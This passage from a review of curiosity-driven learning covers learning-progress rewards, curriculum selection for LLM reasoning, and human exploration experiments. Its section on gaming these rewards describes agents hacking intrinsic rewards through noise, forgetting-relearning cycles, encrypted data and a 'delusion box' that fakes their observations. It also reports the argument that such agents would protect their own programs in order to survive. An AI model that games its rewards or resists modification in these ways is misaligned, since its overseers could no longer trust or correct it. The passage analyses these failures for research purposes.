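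The researchers compared SEC with random selection on puzzles and mathematics, using versions of the model Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy in percent. The three kinds of puzzle were harder than any the models had trained on.

| Test | 3B, random | 3B, SEC | 7B, random | 7B, SEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 47.9 | 54.2 | 56.6 | 55.5 |
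| Zebra (logic puzzles) | 28.5 | 34.5 | 32.1 | 35.5 |
| ARC-1D (finding rules) | 31.3 | 38.1 | 43.6 | 41.8 |
| MATH500 | 66.8 | 67.2 | 77.4 | 76.1 |
| AMC22-23 | 34.5 | 35.1 | 48.6 | 51.1 |
| AIME24 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 13.8 | 17.5 |

SEC helped the smaller model on every test in the table, but the larger model did slightly better with random selection on three of the six. The largest relative gain, 33% on AIME24 for the smaller model, amounts to only six more correct answers out of 240, because the test has 30 problems and the model answered each eight times. Chen and colleagues also report each model's best checkpoint, which favours the method whose scores fluctuate more. Still, the order of practice can matter a great deal. In a separate test, a model that went from hard problems to easy ones did much worse than one that practised in random order.

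Several later methods vary this design. *DUMP* (2025) also scores groups of problems by their average absolute advantage but adds a bonus for groups it has rarely tried. *DéjàQ* (2026) uses learnability to decide which problems to keep as it evolves new ones. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) trains a selector to predict how much the rewards for a problem will vary. This is safer than choosing problems with a predicted success rate of 50%, because a selector that can't distinguish very easy problems from impossible ones may predict 50% for both, even though the model would learn nothing from either. A selector trained on the actual variation would give both a low score.

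Some methods measure improvement more directly. *Ladders of Thought* (2026) groups problems by the number of reasoning steps they need and rewards its bandit for the gain in accuracy over a baseline. *Actor-Curator* (2026) treats problem selection as a bandit problem based on improvements in the model's policy. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) argues that earlier bandits favour subjects in which the model is improving, whether or not this helps it in other subjects, and includes the benefit to other subjects in its reward.

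Success rates probably remain popular because measuring them takes far fewer attempts than measuring progress. A teacher can tell from eight attempts that a problem is neither trivial nor hopeless for the model. To detect a rise in success from 40% to 45%, with the difference at twice its standard error, the teacher would need about 780 attempts before the rise and 780 after it.

### Thirteen agents on an island

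All these methods choose what the learner practises by calculating a number. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) let the agent choose. The MIT researchers placed 13 copies of an agent called Eko on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours, with no task or reward. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic, and received text descriptions of its surroundings. It could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. The island had hills, a tall rock called the Spire, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Every hour the island reset and the agent lost everything except its files, where it kept notes.

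The agents built towers, climbed, drew patterns with the cubes and invented versions of bowling and basketball. Some ran experiments, and six discovered that a block flies much higher if the agent throws it during a jump, which the island's designers hadn't known.

This happened without a computed curiosity reward, though a file encouraged it by telling each agent that it was naturally curious, got bored easily and loved learning new things. The researchers ran five more agents without this file, and with a shorter prompt, to test how much the behaviour depended on it. The model had also learned from human writing beforehand, so its ideas about what is worth trying didn't have to come from its experience on the island.

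The researchers then gave the 13 agents four tasks, with an hour for each, and compared them with 13 new agents that had the same instructions but empty notes. Experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the Spire, against 3.5 for the newcomers. Eight of them built more than two five-block towers, which only two newcomers managed. More than half of the newcomers failed to throw a block onto the Spire from the ground, as did three of the experienced agents. The two groups did about equally well at building the tallest possible tower.

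The model's weights never changed, so the agents could carry over only what they had written down. To test this, the researchers deleted every mention of a particular technique from an agent's notes. One agent had learned to make extra blocks by throwing the rock hard at the ground, and without those notes it built an average of two towers instead of six. Another lost its notes on throwing during a jump and took 19 minutes instead of one to throw a block onto the Spire. Some notes were harmful. One agent had wrongly written that it couldn't reliably stack blocks by placing them, and it built taller towers after the researchers deleted the claim.

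The experiment shows that agents can learn useful things without a computed reward, but it doesn't show that they chose their activities well. The newcomers had no experience of the island, so a better test of the choices would compare Eko with agents that had spent 30 hours on random activities, or on activities chosen by learning progress. Some of the choices look poor. One agent drew figures on the ground in 25 consecutive sessions and was the only one that never found out how to jump onto a platform. Infobae reported that Eunice Yiu, a cognitive scientist at Berkeley, found the behaviour striking but cautioned that more evidence is needed about the processes behind it.

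## How learning-progress rewards can themselves be gamed

An agent that seeks learning progress soon stops earning a reward from television static, but it can still earn rewards without learning anything useful. Its estimate of its progress may be wrong, or the progress may be real but pointless because the agent is relearning something it forgot or memorising facts that nobody needs. In experiments, trained agents have gone through cycles of forgetting and relearning, and have spent a long time practising trivial tasks. Other failures, in which an agent scrambles its data or tampers with its sensors, come from thought experiments.

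### Chance differences that look like progress

Suppose an agent keeps guessing how a fair coin will land, and measures its progress by comparing its last 25 guesses with the 25 before them. It will be wrong half the time however long it practises, but the two sets will rarely contain exactly the same number of mistakes. We can work out the average size of the difference in four steps:

1. Each guess has an error of 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
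2. The average of 25 guesses has a variance of 0.25/25 = 0.01.
3. The difference between two such averages has a variance of 0.02, or a standard deviation of about 0.141.
4. For a bell curve centred on zero, the average absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation. This gives 0.113.

An agent rewarded for absolute learning progress, which counts rises in error as well as falls, receives an average reward of about 0.112 from the coin, by an exact calculation with the binomial distribution.

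The true improvement on a learnable activity can be smaller than this. If an activity's error rate after n trials is exp(−n/100), it is falling by about 0.0037 per trial after 100 trials. The averages over trials 76 to 100 and trials 101 to 125 are centered 25 trials apart, so the true improvement between them is about 25 × 0.0037, or 0.09.

The figure of 0.09 for the learnable activity is slightly too low, because chance affects its measurements too. If each trial is either right or wrong, the measured difference has an average absolute value of about 0.13. That is higher than the coin's 0.11, but an agent that divides its practice in proportion to these values still spends 46% of it on the coin. With nine coins and one learnable activity, the learnable one gets about 12% of the practice, barely more than the 10% it would get from random selection.

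Signed progress, which counts a rise in error as negative, does better because the coin's average is then zero. But in a single comparison, the coin still appears to offer more progress than the learnable activity about a third of the time. An agent also can't choose an activity with a negative probability, so a designer may replace negative values with zero. This raises the coin's average to 0.056, half that of the learnable activity.

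The size of the problem depends on how the agent measures errors. If it predicts a probability of 0.5 for heads instead of guessing, its squared error is 0.25 whichever way the coin lands, so chance produces no differences between windows. With a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the correct prediction of 0.9 gives an error of 0.01 for heads and 0.81 for tails, and the average absolute difference between windows is about 0.05. Impossible tasks cause no trouble because the agent fails every time, but tasks whose outcome depends partly on luck do, like collecting jungle planks in *Minecraft*. If the agent's true success rate stays at 20%, its measured success rates over two windows of 25 attempts will still differ by 0.09 on average.

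Longer windows reduce the coin's average absolute difference, to 0.056 with 100 trials in each window and 0.028 with 400. But the agent then has to spend more time on an activity before it can make a comparison, and it takes longer to notice that its progress has ended. A designer could also square the difference and subtract the variance expected from chance. The coin then averages 0.02 − 0.02 = 0, and the learnable activity averages about 0.0085, the square of its true improvement, but individual estimates would still vary a great deal.

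When Linke and colleagues rewarded their agent for absolute progress, it chose almost equally among its four numbers. Chance differences may help to explain this, but the measure's difficulty with the drifting number would have had the same effect, and the result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Forgetting and relearning

Suppose a network uses the same parameters for two activities, so that practising one raises the error on the other from 0.05 to 0.25. An agent that alternates between them can keep relearning each one.

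With signed progress, the agent should gain almost nothing from forgetting and relearning an activity, because the 0.20 rise in error recorded when it returns cancels the 0.20 it earns by relearning. But if the designer replaces negative progress with zero, or if the agent starts a new record each time it returns, the agent earns 0.20 per cycle. At 20 steps per cycle, that is 0.01 per step, or about 1 in total with a discount factor of 0.99. This is four times the 0.25 the agent could earn by learning a new puzzle box from scratch.

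Absolute progress rewards both the loss and the recovery, so the agent can earn 0.40 from each cycle. Designers use it anyway because it draws the agent back to a skill that is getting worse. With signed progress, the agent stops practising a skill once it has mastered it, and the resulting decline gives it no reason to resume. It returns only when it happens to choose the skill at random and its performance starts to recover.

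OpenAI's *Minecraft* agent went through such cycles of learning and forgetting when its teacher counted only improvements and not declines. Nothing suggests that the agent was forgetting on purpose to earn more reward. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) adopted the OpenAI team's absolute measure, which counts declines too, so that its agents would also practise tasks they were forgetting.

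Psychologists and neuroscientists also disagree about how a learner should respond to rising errors. In a 2024 review of curiosity research, Poli and colleagues suggested measuring learning progress by the fall in prediction error over time. By this measure, progress is negative when the error rises, and the learner should avoid the activity. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, replied that a learner should explore more when its errors rise, because the task may have changed or the learner may be forgetting it.

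They cite three findings about people:

- In an experiment by Collins and Koechlin, exploratory responses rose from 5% to 40% within three or four trials of a change in the task, then slowly fell back to 5%.
- Stahl and Feigenson found that infants explored objects more, and learned more about them, when the objects behaved surprisingly.
- Sayalı and colleagues gave people sums of varying difficulty. Absolute progress explained their behaviour and the changes in their pupil size significantly better than signed progress did.

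The first two findings count against a learner that always avoids rising errors, but they don't specifically support absolute progress, because prediction error and information gain can also increase after a surprise. Only the third finding directly compares the two measures of progress.

Chartouny and colleagues also write that all the common formulas for learning progress steer a learner away from trivial or impossible tasks. But absolute progress measured over short windows does not steer it away from the coin. A learner can reduce this problem by reacting only to changes too large to be due to chance. If its success rate on a task drops from 90% to 50%, the difference between two windows of 25 trials is more than three standard errors, while the coin rarely produces a difference of more than two. But a learner with a threshold of two standard errors would usually miss the slow improvement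 of 0.09 as well.

The disagreement is partly about what the measure is for. Signed progress estimates whether the learner has been getting better, while absolute progress estimates whether anything has changed. After the task changes, the learner needs to find out whether it can improve again, which neither measure estimates. Chartouny and colleagues conclude that there is no single accepted formula and call for experiments that compare several formulas on the same task.

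### Trivia without end

An agent can make only limited learning progress on one source, but it may never run out of sources. A telephone directory, for example, contains thousands of facts that an agent can memorise separately. Unlike television static, the entries stay the same, so the agent's errors fall with practice.

An agent that seeks information gain would find the telephone directory even more rewarding than a puzzle. Identifying a puzzle box's rule from eight equally likely possibilities gives it 3 bits. Learning a random seven-digit number gives it about 23 bits, because there are ten million possibilities, and a page of 100 such numbers gives it about 2,300. The reward depends on how many possibilities the agent eliminates, not on whether it will ever need the numbers.

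Compression progress handles this case better. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) points out that a full measure of compression includes the size of both the model and the data encoded with it. Memorising a telephone number moves 23 bits from the data into the model, so the total stays the same and the agent earns no reward. If the number appears ten times in the agent's history, storing it once and referring back to it does save space. Learning progress and information gain usually leave out the size of the model.

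Zhang and colleagues tested how trivial tasks affect learning progress in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to *Minecraft*. They chose 15 tasks they considered interesting, such as collecting wood or making a stone pickaxe. They then added 90 "boring" tasks, such as collecting a set number of pieces of wood, from two to ten, and 1,023 tasks so hard that they assumed the agent would always fail.

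The experiment compared three ways of choosing tasks. Uniform sampling chose all tasks equally often. A second method chose tasks by absolute learning progress. OMNI also used learning progress, but first asked the language model GPT-3 which tasks a person would find interesting, and divided the chance of selecting a boring task by 1,000. The table gives the median number of tasks, over ten runs, on which the agent reached a success rate of at least 20%.

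| Method | All tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 4 | 3 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| OMNI | 82 | 14 |

Choosing tasks by learning progress avoided the impossible ones and worked far better than uniform sampling. But whenever the agent's success on a boring task changed, the method gave that task more practice, even if it was almost the same as others the agent was already practising. OMNI also uses GPT-3 to choose which tasks are interesting, and this worked nearly as well as a filter the researchers wrote themselves. OMNI also did better in a second game, BabyAI, where the agent learned 8 of 1,364 tasks, compared with 4 using learning progress alone.

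This is direct evidence that learnable but repetitive tasks can distract an agent. It doesn't quite show that useless facts would do the same, since collecting nine pieces of wood requires much the same skill as collecting one. OMNI's agent also learned more of the boring tasks, even though it rarely practised them. A method that measured how practising one task improves performance on all the others might therefore have avoided much of the distraction without any judgement about what is interesting. That method wouldn't protect an agent from being distracted by facts like telephone numbers, where learning one doesn't help with the next.

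Herrmann and Schmidhuber doubt that human judgements will always be a good guide. An artificial agent has different knowledge and learns differently, so it may learn nothing from something that would teach a person. They also argue that a language model has no special access to what it could still learn. An alternative is to multiply learning progress by the probability of needing the knowledge, as Dubey and Griffiths do in their theory of human curiosity. This would make the directory unattractive, but the agent has to estimate that probability, which is hard when nobody has given it a task.

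### Patterns the learner can't find

An agent may also miss something worth learning. Suppose a screen shows a sequence of numbers from 0 to 15, where each number is the remainder when five times the previous number plus three is divided by 16. Starting from 0, the screen shows 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8 and so on, reaching every number once before the sequence repeats. An agent that only counts how often each number appears will find all 16 equally common and treat the screen as noise, even though an agent that remembers the previous number can learn to predict the next one perfectly.

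Some more complicated generators produce sequences that no practical learner can predict. A good pseudo-random generator turns a secret starting value, called a seed, into a long sequence that looks random. If the seed has 128 bits, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible seeds, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years. The agent's prediction error stays level, so a reward for learning progress gives it no incentive to continue.

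This is usually the right decision, since the agent would otherwise be wasting its time. Herrmann and Schmidhuber support it with a theoretical argument about the shortest program that can produce the agent's data within r steps of computation. As r increases, the length of that program falls, and each drop is a breakthrough in compression. Under their assumptions about which data are likely, expected further progress shrinks exponentially with the gap since the last breakthrough. They found the same trend in experiments with three simple computing systems.

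Their measure counts the steps a program needs to produce the data, but not the time it takes to find the program. A pseudo-random generator is short and fast once the agent has the seed, so by their measure its output can be easy to compress even though the agent could never discover how. A long period without progress therefore doesn't prove that an agent is looking at noise. The next objection also depends on this difference between finding a pattern and using it.

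### Encrypting data and revealing the key

At the Singularity Summit in October 2009, Schmidhuber presented compression progress as the principle behind curiosity, science, art and humour. According to a live report in The New Atlantis (2009), he said, for example, that music gives a robot something to compress further, unlike a dark room, and that a good caricaturist can capture a famous face in a few lines.

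Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, has recalled raising an objection in the questions after the talk. He agreed that science helps an agent to compress its observations, but argued that something else would do so far more effectively. The agent could build a machine that works like this:

1. The machine chooses a random 128-bit key and keeps it secret.
2. It takes a string of a million 1s and uses the key to encrypt them.
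3. It shows the agent the result, which looks random and takes a million bits to store.
4. It reveals the key. The agent can now describe the whole string as a million 1s encrypted with that key, which takes perhaps a few hundred bits.
5. It chooses a new key and starts again.

The agent makes almost a million bits of compression progress each round. No other source of data could give it much more than the machine does, because an agent can't save more bits than it has observed. The key has to come from outside the agent, since an agent that already knew it could compress the string immediately and would make no progress.

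Yudkowsky argued more broadly that people who propose a goal for an AI tend to think of the good ways of achieving it. Schmidhuber thought of physics and music, but a powerful agent would search for whatever produced the highest reward.

Yudkowsky's account doesn't include an answer from Schmidhuber, but Schmidhuber's formula provides part of one. The formula compares how well the old and new models compress the same history. After the first round, the agent's model could include the rule "look for a key after each scrambled passage and use it". When the second key arrives, the old model can already apply that rule, so both models compress the history about equally well and the agent earns almost no reward.

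This works only if the model can look ahead in the history to find the key. A neural network that encodes the bits in order reaches the scrambled passage before the key. If the agent retrains the network so that its parameters contain the latest key, the encoded passage becomes much shorter, and the agent can collect the reward every round. A machine that kept switching to new encryption methods could also make the old rule useless.

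An agent with unlimited computing power would gain nothing from being given the key, because it could find the short description of the encrypted string without it. The objection therefore applies only to agents that can't break the encryption, which includes every real agent. It also requires an agent that can design such a machine and plan around it, so we can't infer much from it about how the simple robots and game-playing agents in current experiments will behave.

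### Agents that control what they observe

An agent could also bypass the outside world and change its own observations. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), imagine a "delusion box" between an agent and its environment. At each step, the agent can program the box to change its observations. They ask which ideal agents, knowing as much as their experience allows, would use the box.

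| Agent | What it seeks | Its use of the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | reward, which is part of its observations | shows itself the maximum reward |
| Goal-seeking | observations that satisfy a goal | shows itself those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | correct predictions | shows itself a sequence it can predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | observations that rule out possible environments | avoids using the box constantly |

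The reinforcement-learning agent will use the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. If its average reward without the box is 0.5 per step and the maximum is 1, Ring and Orseau calculate that a two-thirds probability that the box exists is enough. The prediction-seeking agent behaves like the agent in the dark room, except that it can use the box to make its observations predictable wherever it is.

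The knowledge-seeking agent learns little from the box because the box only shows what the agent has chosen to see. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau said that rewards are easy to fake but "knowledge cannot be faked by manipulating the environment", because an agent already knows whatever it would put into the environment.

Orseau's argument assumes an agent with a single set of beliefs. Many curious agents have one network that chooses actions and another that predicts their results. The first could learn to display one new pattern after another, and the second could learn each pattern and generate a reward for learning progress. This would work only if the second network couldn't work out the patterns from the first network's actions. Yudkowsky's machine gets around the argument differently, by using a random key that the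 agent doesn't know in advance.

Tampering with memory could have a similar effect. An agent that can erase what its world model has learned can learn the same things again. Signed learning progress penalizes the agent for the resulting rise in error, but only if the record of its earlier errors survives. Orseau told Muehlhauser that agents would generally find it difficult to detect changes to their memories, so an agent might be rewarded repeatedly for the same discovery, whether it or something else erased the memory.

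Ring and Orseau also consider agents whose programs are part of the environment and can change. The reinforcement-learning agent then has a strong reason to protect its program, because it can use the box to receive the maximum reward for as long as the program survives. In a simplified case, they argue that its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is survival. The knowledge-seeking agent also has a reason to survive, but it still has to explore, because protecting its program gives it no new knowledge.

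They call their conclusions "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems, and did not test any of the agents in experiments. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* later proposed defining an agent's goal in terms of its model of the environment instead of its raw observations. The agent could not then achieve its goal by changing what a sensor reports. This requires an accurate model, which a curious agent is least likely to have when it starts exploring.

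### An ideal agent that ignores noise

The knowledge-seeking agent of 2011 considers only deterministic environments, in which the same actions always lead to the same observations. It therefore treats every new picture of television static as evidence about which environment it is in. Orseau acknowledged to Muehlhauser that the agent might stare at an untuned television forever.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, proposed a replacement, KL-KSA, that also considers environments with randomness. They proved that it doesn't treat noise as information, avoids traps it could never leave, and learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take. They also report that it behaved as expected in various toy experiments.

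Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, explain the difference between the two kinds of agent. Both have a set of hypotheses about the environment, ν, with a weight w_ν for each. The probability they give to an observation e is

ξ(e) = Σ w_ν·ν(e)

where ν(e) is its probability under hypothesis ν. An observation can be improbable because the agent doesn't know which hypothesis is right, or because the hypotheses themselves say that the outcome is random. In a deterministic environment, only the first is possible. An agent that seeks improbable observations will then learn about its environment.

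The two agents behave differently when observations are random. Suppose both are certain that each of the 100 dots on a television is equally likely to be black or white, so any particular picture has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. An agent rewarded with −log₂ ξ(e), a close relative of the 2011 agent, earns 100 bits from every picture. KL-KSA is rewarded for changes in the weights of its hypotheses. After an observation, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by ν(e)/ξ(e). All the remaining hypotheses give the picture the same probability, so this ratio is 1, the weights stay the same, and KL-KSA earns nothing.

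*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) also describes the first agent as distracted by noise, although both agents eventually behave optimally in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate.

Even with an ideal agent, the exact formula affects which observations earn a reward. Aslanides and colleagues define KL-KSA's reward as the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs, which can be negative. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and gives the remaining 10% to the coin being fair. If it sees tails, it becomes less certain, and this reward is −0.47 bits. The divergence between its new and old beliefs is 0.34 bits. When the agent uses its own beliefs to calculate the average reward in advance, both measures give the same result, so they lead to the same plans. The difference could affect an agent that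 learns from the rewards it receives, much as the choice between signed and absolute progress would.

KL-KSA would also lose interest in Yudkowsky's machine. Once it knew how the machine worked, each new key would be just another random number. The telephone directory would still attract it, because the numbers are fixed and the agent learns something about its environment from each one.

The proof also applies only to an agent that can weigh every hypothesis in its set exactly. No computer can do this when the set includes every environment that a computer could simulate. Aslanides and colleagues therefore describe such agents as models of rational behaviour rather than practical algorithms. Their experiments used small grid worlds and approximations. An agent that uses a neural network has to approximate its beliefs, as VIME does, so the proof doesn't guarantee that it will ignore noise.

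## What infants, children and adults choose to explore

Psychologists study what makes people curious by letting them explore freely, calculating quantities such as novelty and learning progress from each person's experience, and checking which of these predict what the person does next. They rely on behavior because people can't report what rewards their brains compute, and can't weigh every hypothesis about their surroundings as an ideal knowledge-seeking agent does.

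### When infants look away

Infants too young to choose between games can still look away from something. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin found in *The Goldilocks Effect* (2012) that an infant's chance of looking away followed a U-shaped curve, high when the next event in a sequence was very predictable or very surprising and lower in between.

An infant who sought prediction errors would have kept watching the most surprising events, so the curve is evidence against that explanation. It is weaker evidence that infants seek learning progress, because an event's predictability doesn't show whether the infant is learning anything. A fixed preference for moderately surprising events would produce the same curve.

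Poli, Serino and colleagues tested the role of learning more directly in *Infants tailor their attention to maximize learning* (2020). *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) reports that the infants kept looking at a sequence of partly random events while they were gaining a lot of information from it, and tended to look away when it offered little to learn. The study measured information gain, so we can't tell from it whether infants respond to that or to a fall in their own errors. The 2022 paper adds that being sensitive to information gain doesn't mean people use it to decide what to explore next. Testing that requires giving participants a choice of what to explore.

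### A game of hide-and-seek

Earlier tests with adults had found no sign that learning progress influenced what they chose. Poli and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment in which Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb let people choose among 64 games of varying difficulty and asked them how much they were improving. Their answers did not predict which games they chose next. They moved from easier to harder games and preferred new games to familiar ones. But people may be poor judges of their own progress, so Poli and colleagues calculated it from behaviour.

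In an online game, 55 adults played with three cartoon characters. When a participant clicked on a character, it hid behind a long hedge, and the participant clicked where they expected it to reappear. One character reappeared in the same area for a long time, but with a lot of random scatter. Another reappeared very close to its usual spot, but that spot often moved. The third was in between on both counts. Participants could switch characters at any time and earned nothing for good guesses. The game ended when any character had hidden 35 times, which took 74 rounds on average.

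The researchers used a model of learning to estimate participants' prediction errors, and defined current progress as the previous error minus the latest one. The odds that a participant would leave a character were 12% lower when current progress was one standard deviation higher.

When participants left a character, they chose between two others, and both novelty and expected progress predicted which one they picked. An advantage of one standard deviation in novelty multiplied the odds of picking a character by 2.4, compared with 1.3 for expected progress. The influence of novelty weakened as the game went on. Afterwards, participants tended to name the in-between character as their favourite. They liked the widely scattered one least, and it was the only one whose position they did not get better at predicting.

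Poli and colleagues call this direct evidence that people maximise learning progress, but their measures make that hard to establish. Expected progress is the latest error, E, minus the error that the model expects next. If the model previously expected an error of Ē, and adjusts this by a fraction α of the difference, then

expected progress = E − [Ē + α(E − Ē)] = (1 − α)(E − Ē)

Expected progress measures how much worse the last guess was than usual. If a character's typical error is 20, the last error was 30 and α is 0.3, expected progress is 7, even when the character hides at random. The next guess will probably be closer, but only because the last one was unusually bad. People who returned to characters with high expected progress may therefore have returned to whichever character had last surprised them. Current progress has a similar weakness because it compares two successive errors.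 People who left when it was low may simply have left after a bad guess.

Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, later gave a similar touchscreen game to 102 four-year-olds and analysed the choices of 87 of them. The children played for about four minutes on average. When they switched, they favoured more novel characters and those with higher expected progress. The evidence for novelty was strong, while the effect of expected progress only just reached statistical significance. The size of the expected error had no detectable effect.

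Some children got better at predicting where the characters would appear, but the group as a whole did not. Much of the progress the model recorded was therefore probably due to chance. Children whose guesses improved over time were more likely to stay with a character while they were making progress. The paper contradicts itself about whether the other children did the same. Its results section says they did, but its discussion and the sign of the reported coefficient indicate that they left when progress was high. These children also tended to stay with familiar characters, so children who prefer novelty when choosing the next character are not always more willing to leave the current one.

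What guides exploration can also differ between people. In *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Koolen and colleagues (2024) had 70 current and recent students play a longer version of the game and fill in a questionnaire about autistic traits. The researchers divided them by their scores for insistence on sameness, which reflects a need for predictability. Both groups favoured novel characters. Expected progress guided the next choice only among the 26 people with high scores, while the 31 with low scores favoured characters for which they could expect small errors.

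When the researchers used reports from participants' parents instead, neither effect was significant, but this comparison included only 14 high scorers and 17 low scorers. If the difference is real, whether a study of adults finds an effect of learning progress could depend on who takes part.

### Four families of monsters

The hide-and-seek game measures how far off a guess is, but it has no point at which a player has mastered a character. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) gave people tasks they could master and one they couldn't. The 382 participants, recruited online, were each paid $1 regardless of how well they did. In each round, a participant chose one of four families of cartoon monsters, saw a member of that family, guessed which of two foods it liked, and found out whether the guess was right.

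The families differed in the rule that linked a monster's appearance to its food:

- In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, such as the size of a flame, and that feature determined the food.
- In the medium family, two features varied but only one mattered.
- In the hard family, the food depended on a combination of two features.
- In the random family, two features varied but the program chose the preferred food at random every time.

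Everyone first played 15 compulsory rounds with each family and then made 250 free choices. The researchers told 196 people to maximise their learning about all four families and to expect a test. They told the other 186 only that they could choose whatever they liked. On average, the two groups divided their choices like this:

| Group | Easiest | Medium | Hard | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to maximise learning | 20.6% | 19.3% | 23.2% | 36.9% |
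| Free to choose | 33.0% | 21.4% | 22.2% | 23.4% |

People who were trying to learn as much as possible spent about 92 of their 250 rounds on the random family, where there was nothing to learn. They had some reason to choose it. The instructions asked them to learn about all four families, which implied that all four could be learned, and they were worst at the random one. The group without a learning goal chose it slightly less than a quarter of the time.

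The instruction still helped overall. Ten and colleagues counted a family as mastered when someone got at least 13 of 15 consecutive guesses right. By this standard, 45% of people with a learning goal (88 of 196) mastered all three learnable families, compared with 28% of those without one (52 of 186). The best learners in both groups tended to choose families that were moderately difficult for them at the time. Those who fell short usually chose families that were too hard if they had a learning goal and too easy if they didn't.

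To find out what guided these choices, the researchers gave each family a value, U:

U = w_PC·PC + w_LP·LP

PC is the share of correct answers in a person's last 15 guesses about that family. LP is the absolute difference between the shares correct in the first ten and the last nine of those guesses, two sets that overlap by four. The weights w_PC and w_LP differ from person to person, and a person is more likely to choose a family with a higher value.

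Suppose someone has mastered the easiest family, so that her percentage correct (PC) is 1 and her learning progress (LP) is 0. Of 15 trials with the hard family, she got 10 right, including 5 of the first ten and 8 of the last nine, so PC is 0.67 and LP is 0.39. With the random family, PC is about 0.5. She will choose the hard family if she cares only about LP, but if she prefers a low PC and ignores LP, she will choose the random family, as an agent that seeks prediction error would.

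A model with both terms predicted choices better than a model with either term alone for 71% of the people with a learning goal and 74% of those without one. The average fit corresponds to a probability of about 38% for the family a person chose, compared with 25% for random choice, so much of the behaviour remained unexplained.

The fit also doesn't show that people generally sought progress. Ten and colleagues rescaled each person's two weights so that their squares added up to 1. The weight on progress then averaged 0.08 among people who were free to choose and 0.06 among those told to learn, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 in each group. Many people must therefore have had negative weights. They tended to avoid families on which their performance was changing, and including progress improves the predictions for them too.

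The researchers next compared people at two extremes, though most participants belonged to neither group. One group cared about progress but hardly at all about the percentage correct. The other preferred a low percentage correct and largely ignored progress.

| Outcome | Driven by progress | Driven by low percentage correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mastered at least two families | 90.5% | 70.6% |
| Mastered all three learnable families | 64.3% | 35.0% |

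Both groups challenged themselves, but after about 80 free choices, people drawn to tasks with a low percentage correct increasingly switched from the hard family of tasks to the random one, while people driven by progress did not. This is what we would expect if seeking errors draws people away from tasks they have mastered and following progress keeps them away from tasks they can't learn.

However, Ten and colleagues inferred these motives from the same 250 rounds in which they measured learning. Someone who learns the hard family easily will make progress while choosing it, so the model may classify her as driven by progress because she is a good learner. Randomly assigning people to follow one strategy or the other could separate these explanations.

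Luck also inflates LP, as it does other absolute measures of progress. On the random family, the two shares of correct answers will differ by about 0.14 on average however long someone plays, while LP is close to zero on a mastered family. A person who seeks high LP should therefore still prefer the random family to one she has mastered.

### A search for money among random pictures

In the monster game, each choice leads directly to a result. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines exploration that takes many steps. Participants saw a picture with three grey discs below it, and clicking on a disc took them to another picture. Five times, they had to find one of three goal pictures, worth 2, 3 or 4 Swiss francs. The researchers told them about the goals and their values but not how the pictures were connected.

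There were 61 pictures, or states. Six formed a path to a goal, two were traps that sent people back to the start, and three were the goals. The other 50 formed a random region that contained no money, which participants could enter from the fourth picture on the path. In the region, two of the three discs led at random to another picture there, and the third always led back to the path. Everyone visited the region at least once, because the program assigned its entrance to whichever disc they first clicked at the fourth picture.

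The other two goals existed, but participants had practically no chance of reaching them, so they all kept finding the same goal, which was worth 2 francs for some and 3 or 4 for others. Someone who had found the 2-franc goal could return to it four more times and earn 10 francs in total. If she had found the 4-franc goal in the second round and returned to it each time, she would have earned 18, so she had a good reason to keep looking. Someone who had found the 4-franc goal had no financial reason to explore.

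Modirshanechi and colleagues analysed data from 57 people. During the first search, participants learned to avoid the traps and spent more time in the random region. In later rounds, people who had found the 2-franc goal searched the longest and spent the most time in the random region. There was no sign that their searches got shorter. Some people who had found the 4-franc goal also kept visiting the random region.

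Poor memory for the route doesn't explain this. When participants were asked after the experiment to draw the connections between pictures, 30 of the 57 correctly drew the whole path from the traps to the last picture before the goal. The analysis left out four people who took more than three times as many actions as their group's average. The researchers considered them inattentive, but some may have been unusually persistent explorers.

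The team then fitted four models to people's choices. All four included a reward for money, and three added an intrinsic reward, one each for novelty, surprise and information gain. Surprise meant how improbable the next picture was, given the current picture and the chosen disc. The fourth explored only because its initial estimates of the monetary reward were optimistic. The researchers fitted each model to two-thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest. The novelty model explained most people's choices best, followed by the information-gain model. The novelty model correctly predicted more than 40% of individual choices in the first round and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing.

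All the models allowed for forgetting, so an agent seeking information gain could relearn what it had forgotten. The information-gain model still fitted less well, so its poorer fit can't be explained simply by people forgetting what they have learned about the region while an agent with perfect memory stops learning about it.

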